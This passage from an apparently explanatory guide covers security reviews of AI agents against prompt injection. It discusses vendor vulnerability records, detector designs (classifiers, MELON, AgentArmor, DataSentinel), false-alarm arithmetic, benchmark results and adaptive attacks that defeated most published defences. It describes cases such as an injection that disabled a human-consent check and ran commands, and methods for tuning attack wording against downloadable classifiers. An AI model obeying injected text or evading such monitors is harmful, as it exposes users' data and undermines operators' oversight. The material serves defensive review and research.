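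Microsoft's position is reasonable for a public catalogue. A user who makes Copilot reveal its instructions has not gained access to anyone else's data, and a vendor that treated every odd response as a vulnerability would have little time for cases like EchoLeak. Records from two other vendors are consistent with the same test, since both describe flaws that crossed a boundary. Amazon recorded a flaw in a tool for building agents, which is listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. An injection could set a parameter that turned off the request for human consent, then run commands. According to GCVE, GitLab recorded a flaw in which a logged-in user's text could make an agent run commands that appeared to come from other users.

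Not everyone who issues CVE numbers applies this test. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's incident-response centre CIRCL, lists 29 records under CWE-1427. One covers an injection that reveals the system prompt of the program OpsTree REMS, much like the one in Russell's report, which Microsoft rejected. The security company VulnCheck assigned it a CVE number, reasoning that the prompt could help an attacker write further injections.

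Copilot's history gives researchers who want design flaws recorded a stronger argument. In 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot, which Microsoft classed as critical and patched. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* points out that the patch closed the path Varonis had found but left the underlying architecture unchanged. If vendors record only completed attacks, their customers learn about the shared design problem only through separate incidents.

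To earn a reward for a Copilot flaw, a researcher must give clear steps to reproduce it on the latest version, and Microsoft must rate it Critical or Important. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail three tries in a row about 73% of the time, so the researcher should report the success rate and the number of attempts along with the steps. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws are often probabilistic and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

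An architectural review can include weaknesses that a vendor would not accept as vulnerabilities, because it is meant to tell one client what could go wrong. If injected text has no route to a harmful sink, the reviewer can list the weakness as an observation, without a severity score, and name the change that would turn it into a finding. A leaked system prompt would be an observation unless it contained a password.

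### How reports fail

Some reports recommend only "add a guardrail", which usually means a detector or a second model that checks text or actions. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, link filter and list of permitted domains. The developer also can't tell when the work is complete, because any detector satisfies the recommendation, however many attacks it misses. A detector can be a good interim measure for the shop, but the finding should stay open until code limits the path.

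A single finding for the path, with the wordings as evidence, shows the developers which two functions need changing. Other reports have one finding for each payload, or wording of an attack. If three of the reviewer's 12 wordings had worked, a report like that would have had three findings. The agent would have looked three times as bad, and the developers might have blocked three phrases instead of changing the functions.

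Reporting the components of an attack path separately can understate its severity. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* explains that SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, none of them very worrying alone. Separate reports might have led to three low scores and no fix. Microsoft assigned one CVE number to the whole chain and rated it critical.

Reports also go wrong after delivery, when a manager marks a finding "risk accepted" without recording who accepted it or for how long. Suppose the shop accepts the risk of undeserved refunds because each is limited to $200. A year later, the manager has left and someone has raised the limit to $2,000, but the finding is still marked "accepted". OWASP advises that someone at the appropriate level of the organisation explicitly review and accept high risks before release. The entry should name that person and give the reason and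 conditions for the acceptance, which should expire on a fixed date or when a condition changes. The $200 limit is one of the shop's conditions, so raising it would reopen the finding.

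## Combining the review with runtime detection

The shop has 30 days to repair the path from tickets to customer records, and paths in some agents take much longer to repair. Until then, runtime detection can reduce the risk by flagging or blocking suspected injections while the agent is in use. The reviewer has to judge how much protection a particular detector gives, then help the client decide which repairs can wait.

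### Where detectors sit

The most common detector is a classifier on incoming content, a small model that reads each tool result before the agent does and scores it between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, code either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Developers can add a classifier without changing the agent or its model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages, emails and files before they reach Gemini's planner, the part that chooses the next step. Anthropic runs similar checks, which it calls probes, on tool results in many of its products.

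DataSentinel checks incoming text by passing it to a second model, after an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from the instruction.

An action monitor compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. Just before Gemini changes something on a website or in a connected app, Google's Action Safety Agent receives the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. It asks the user to confirm anything with real-world consequences. MELON, a research system, makes the comparison by running the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from text in the results, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

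As with labels, a vague request such as "Deal with this ticket" gives a monitor little to compare an injected action with.

Other software analyses the whole run so far. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, present a system from ByteDance that turns the record of a run into a graph and checks it before each tool call:

1. The software adds a node for each prompt, tool call and result, and for any reasoning the model wrote down. It splits each call into the tool's name and its parameters.
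2. A dependency analyser infers which earlier text led to the new call and links the two.
3. A registry adds security details about the tools and data involved.
4. The software labels the nodes for confidentiality and integrity, and blocks the call if the labels break a policy.

If a ticket contained an attacker's email address, the graph would link the ticket to the recipient in send_email, and a policy could refuse any recipient that came from a ticket. The labels resemble those in FIDES, but FIDES treats everything in the context as having influenced a call, while AgentArmor tries to infer which parts did. AgentArmor should therefore block less ordinary work, though a wrong inference could let an attack through. Wang and colleagues report that AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3% and lowered task completion by only about 1%.

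Checks on outgoing data can work without recognising the injection. OpenAI's Safe Url looks for requests that would pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, OpenAI either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. The check also covers pages opened in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't say how many of the rest Safe Url catches.

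A check on outgoing data can be a detector or an enforced limit. If the shop searched each web address for a customer's phone number, an injection could evade that detector by making the model write the digits backwards. If fetch_url could open only the exact addresses on a fixed list, the model couldn't send the number in an address, even disguised. Google uses fixed rules for Gemini's outgoing links because, it says, no detector catches every injection.

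### False alarms

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 items, 10 of which contain injections. It has 95% recall, which means it catches 95% of the injections, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless items:

Injections caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. If each alarm took a minute to check, someone would spend 83 hours finding nine or ten injections.

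These rates are plausible for an agent that browses the open web. The scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about 10 injections per million addresses. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026), who develops a competing detector, cites a classifier with a 0.5% false-alarm rate but cautions that such low rates come from test data that matches the training data. Where attacks are more common, a larger share of alarms are real. If 10 of the shop's 10,000 tickets were malicious, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms, and about one alarm in six would be real.

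If alarms stop tasks automatically, false alarms will interrupt users' work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per tool result, an agent that reads ten tool results per task would lose about 5% of its tasks (1 − 0.995¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Real detectors vary widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu first ran the benchmarks' correct tool calls without a model to get results known to be harmless, then planted injections, ran the same calls again, and counted any result that changed as injected. The paper also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and code.

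The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless items raised an alarm.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks blocked | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
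| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave the maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It led on BIPIA because its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and a buyer who saw only that result would choose one of the worst detectors for an agent like those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on similar tool results, but Liu found no attacks from either benchmark in the five training datasets he searched.

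Detectors ranked similarly on the two agent benchmarks for false alarms, but not for detection. The shop should therefore run each candidate detector on its own logged tool results and count how many tasks it would block. This takes little effort and requires no attacks. The test should present text exactly as the live system will, because the format strongly affects the results. For one detector, Sheltron, specifying that the input was a tool result cut false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

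The detection rates are upper bounds because Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis found that attackers in an open competition favoured techniques that common benchmarks underrepresent.

A correct alarm can still prevent the agent from finishing the user's task if the detector discards the whole document along with the injection. An attacker who can't control an agent may therefore still be able to stop it working. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack.

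### Attacks designed to beat the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero. The researchers argue that the original tests used either fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

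The researchers' automated attacks repeat a loop in which software proposes attack texts, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to propose more. They built three versions, one based on gradients (calculations from the model's internals), one on reinforcement learning, and one on a search in which a model rewrites earlier attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They put few limits on the attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

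| Defence | Type | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% success |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| DataSentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Marking text and repeating the request | Over 95% success against each |
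| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% success |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. Meta-SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, close to AgentArmor's 3%. Wang and colleagues call AgentArmor insensitive to adaptive attacks, but a low success rate for fixed attacks isn't enough to show that.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, so a classifier couldn't have caught them without also flagging many legitimate ones. This trade-off may explain why PIGuard did slightly better, since it flagged nearly a third of the harmless results in Liu's test. On a subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

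The search attack on the classifiers used each classifier's confidence score, which a stranger filing tickets normally can't see. But many classifiers are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one the shop uses can test thousands of wordings on their own computer and then file a single ticket.

None of the 12 defences limits an agent's tools in code, so the results aren't evidence against enforced separation. The researchers still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. However, the attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

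### Results from 2026

Models and their safeguards have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports how many test scenarios attackers broke at least once. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, where the safeguard was a set of probes. They had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser test, where the safeguard was auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The figures are for models using extended thinking.

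| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browser result for Opus 4.8 is the best evidence here for combining layers. Without safeguards, attackers broke that model in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios, and the safeguards stopped almost all of those attacks. Probes alone were much less effective. In the coding test, attackers succeeded in 8 scenarios against Anthropic's Mythos 5 without protection and in 11 with probes on, though a difference that small may be chance.

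Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, by the rule of three. The coding attacker had trained against earlier models and never learned from its failures against Opus 5 or the probes, so the test was easier to pass than one using an attack designed for the exact defence. Anthropic ran these evaluations on its own products.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found few failures when attacks arrived directly through chat, but that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is the relevant case for an agent. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with a monitor, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, from 17.6% to 1.75%. That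 result doesn't measure how well the guardrails work in a finished product. Google's account of Gemini's layers gives no success rates.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a success rate of 0.5% and 500 attempts:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

If a defence stopped 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who filed 500 tickets would still have about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Filing that many is easy with a script.

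Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with Anthropic's results and with the Opus 4.5 results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The coding figure is the share of scenarios broken at least once without probes.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
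| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The likely reason is that a single average covers easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against one agent in a hundred and never against the other 99. The average rate is 0.5%, but 500 attempts on a randomly chosen agent would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once. An owner can't tell from the average whether their agent is the weak one. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, so the real chance could be higher or lower than 92%.

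The type of task also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's later computer-use test also had 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in only one of them against Opus 5. If the tests are the same, that is rapid progress in about five months.

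### The dispute over guardrails

In his article on the lethal trifecta, Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web application security. An attacker can get past a detector that misses one attack in 20 by trying repeatedly, which doesn't work against a parameterised query. He advises users to avoid combining the trifecta's three capabilities at all.

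The laboratories also accept that detectors miss attacks. Anthropic has called a 1% attack success rate "meaningful risk" and says no browser agent is immune. OpenAI says a defence can't rely only on filtering incoming text. They therefore combine models trained to resist injection with monitoring and limits on actions. Google designs each of Gemini's layers of defence assuming that another could miss something.

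Anthropic also argues that an attack must defeat both its probes, which examine incoming data, and its action classifier, which examines outgoing tool calls. It says its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes discovery more likely.

If two layers each missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both if their errors were independent, but the errors may well be related. A text that makes a harmful action look like a normal part of the job could get past both the classifier that reads it and the monitor that judges the action. Munirathinam found that a combination of detectors caught all 20 texts that had evaded one of them. Those texts were written to evade only that detector, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the combination.

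The argument about discovery holds only if somebody reads the logs. It is also weaker for the support agent than for a private assistant, because anyone can file tickets under different names and learn from the replies.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) takes the middle position that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that blocking is getting much better in specific cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more optimistic, but its headline goes further than 129 scenarios can support.

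Willison's standard is right when a single successful attack would be a disaster, such as the support agent leaking the whole customer table. It's too strict when the shop could absorb or undo the harm, because stopping 95% of attacks would then prevent most of the loss. General-purpose browser agents are the hardest cases because they need access to private accounts and untrusted pages as well as the ability to act. The laboratories ship these agents with layers of safeguards, while Willison's advice would rule them out. The reviewer of a narrower agent can often avoid choosing between these approaches by finding a limit that code can enforce.

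### How the review and the detector help each other

The map and findings show the people who run the detector where to put it. While the original support agent's theft path is open, they should screen tickets, web pages, and the free-text fields that lookup_customer returns. A detector attached only to read_ticket would miss an injection in a delivery note.

The map also lists the sinks to log. For each email, the log should record the recipient, the ticket, every customer number the agent looked up in that session, the detector's scores and the model version. An investigator can then see whose data might have left the system. The log will contain private data, so it needs its own access limits.

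The findings also show which actions to hold. For example, code could hold any email if the agent has looked up a customer whose address differs from the recipient's. This rule compares two tool calls, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the injection. None of the seven controls in the OWASP checklist made such a comparison. The rule is close to an enforced limit, but it would fail if the agent saved a record in memory and sent it in a later session, so the log also has to track data between sessions.

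The reviewer should examine the detector as part of the system. If the detector times out, the agent should wait instead of reading the text unscreened. Alerts contain attackers' text, so if another model sorts the alerts, the alert queue is a new source of injections. An attacker could also file hundreds of suspicious-looking tickets to hide a real attack among the alerts.

The team can in turn use alerts and incidents to correct the map. Suppose a code check holds an outgoing email to an unknown recipient, but the classifier flagged nothing in that session. Either the classifier missed the injection or the text arrived through a source that nobody screened. The team reads the logged context and finds the instruction in the name of a file attached to the ticket. The reviewer adds file names to the map and checks every path that starts there, since an instruction in a file name may also be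 able to trigger a refund.

An incident can also become a permanent test. Google turns what its attack testers find into automated tests that run continuously. For retraining, variety seems to matter more than quantity. Help Net Security reports that researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The most effective of three new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on more examples, and in 11 against the other. The researchers think this is at least partly because the larger set repeated the same few techniques in different words. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. The shop should therefore keep examples of different techniques, not just more blocked tickets.

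A month without alerts doesn't justify closing a finding, because attackers may not have tried to exploit it, or the detector may have missed their attempts. The team can plant a harmless test injection every week to confirm that screening and alerts still work, but a passed test is weak evidence that they would catch new attacks.

### Deciding whether detection is enough

The decision depends mainly on what would happen if the detector failed.

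| What the review found | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can start the path, one success would do serious harm, and code can prevent it | Close the path by design before release. If the agent is already live, switch off a tool until the repair is ready. | A ticket that gets another customer's record emailed to the attacker |
| Each success causes a small loss, and code caps the total | Accept detection until a fixed date | Undeserved refunds, once the payment system has a daily cap |
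| Code already limits the harm to something minor | Keep detection as an extra layer, with no end date | A false claim about the customer's own parcel |
| One success would do serious harm, and any limit that prevented it would make the feature useless | Do not ship the feature | An agent that must read any website, see every customer's record and write to anyone without approval |
| Nobody can say what the agent reads or what its tools can do | Do not ship until the map is complete | An agent connected to an outside server whose tools change without notice |

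The support agent's refund path doesn't yet qualify for the second row, because its only limit is $200 per call and an attacker can trigger many calls. If the shop capped refunds at $1,000 a day in the payment system and used a detector while building the order checks, it could lose at most $30,000 through refunds over 30 days, even if the detector missed every attack. The manager can decide whether that loss is acceptable without relying on the supplier's claimed detection rate.

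If $30,000 is too much, the shop can lower the cap or turn off issue_refund until the order checks are ready. If it accepts the risk, the finding lists the cap among its conditions, and code should disable issue_refund on the expiry date if they aren't live by then.
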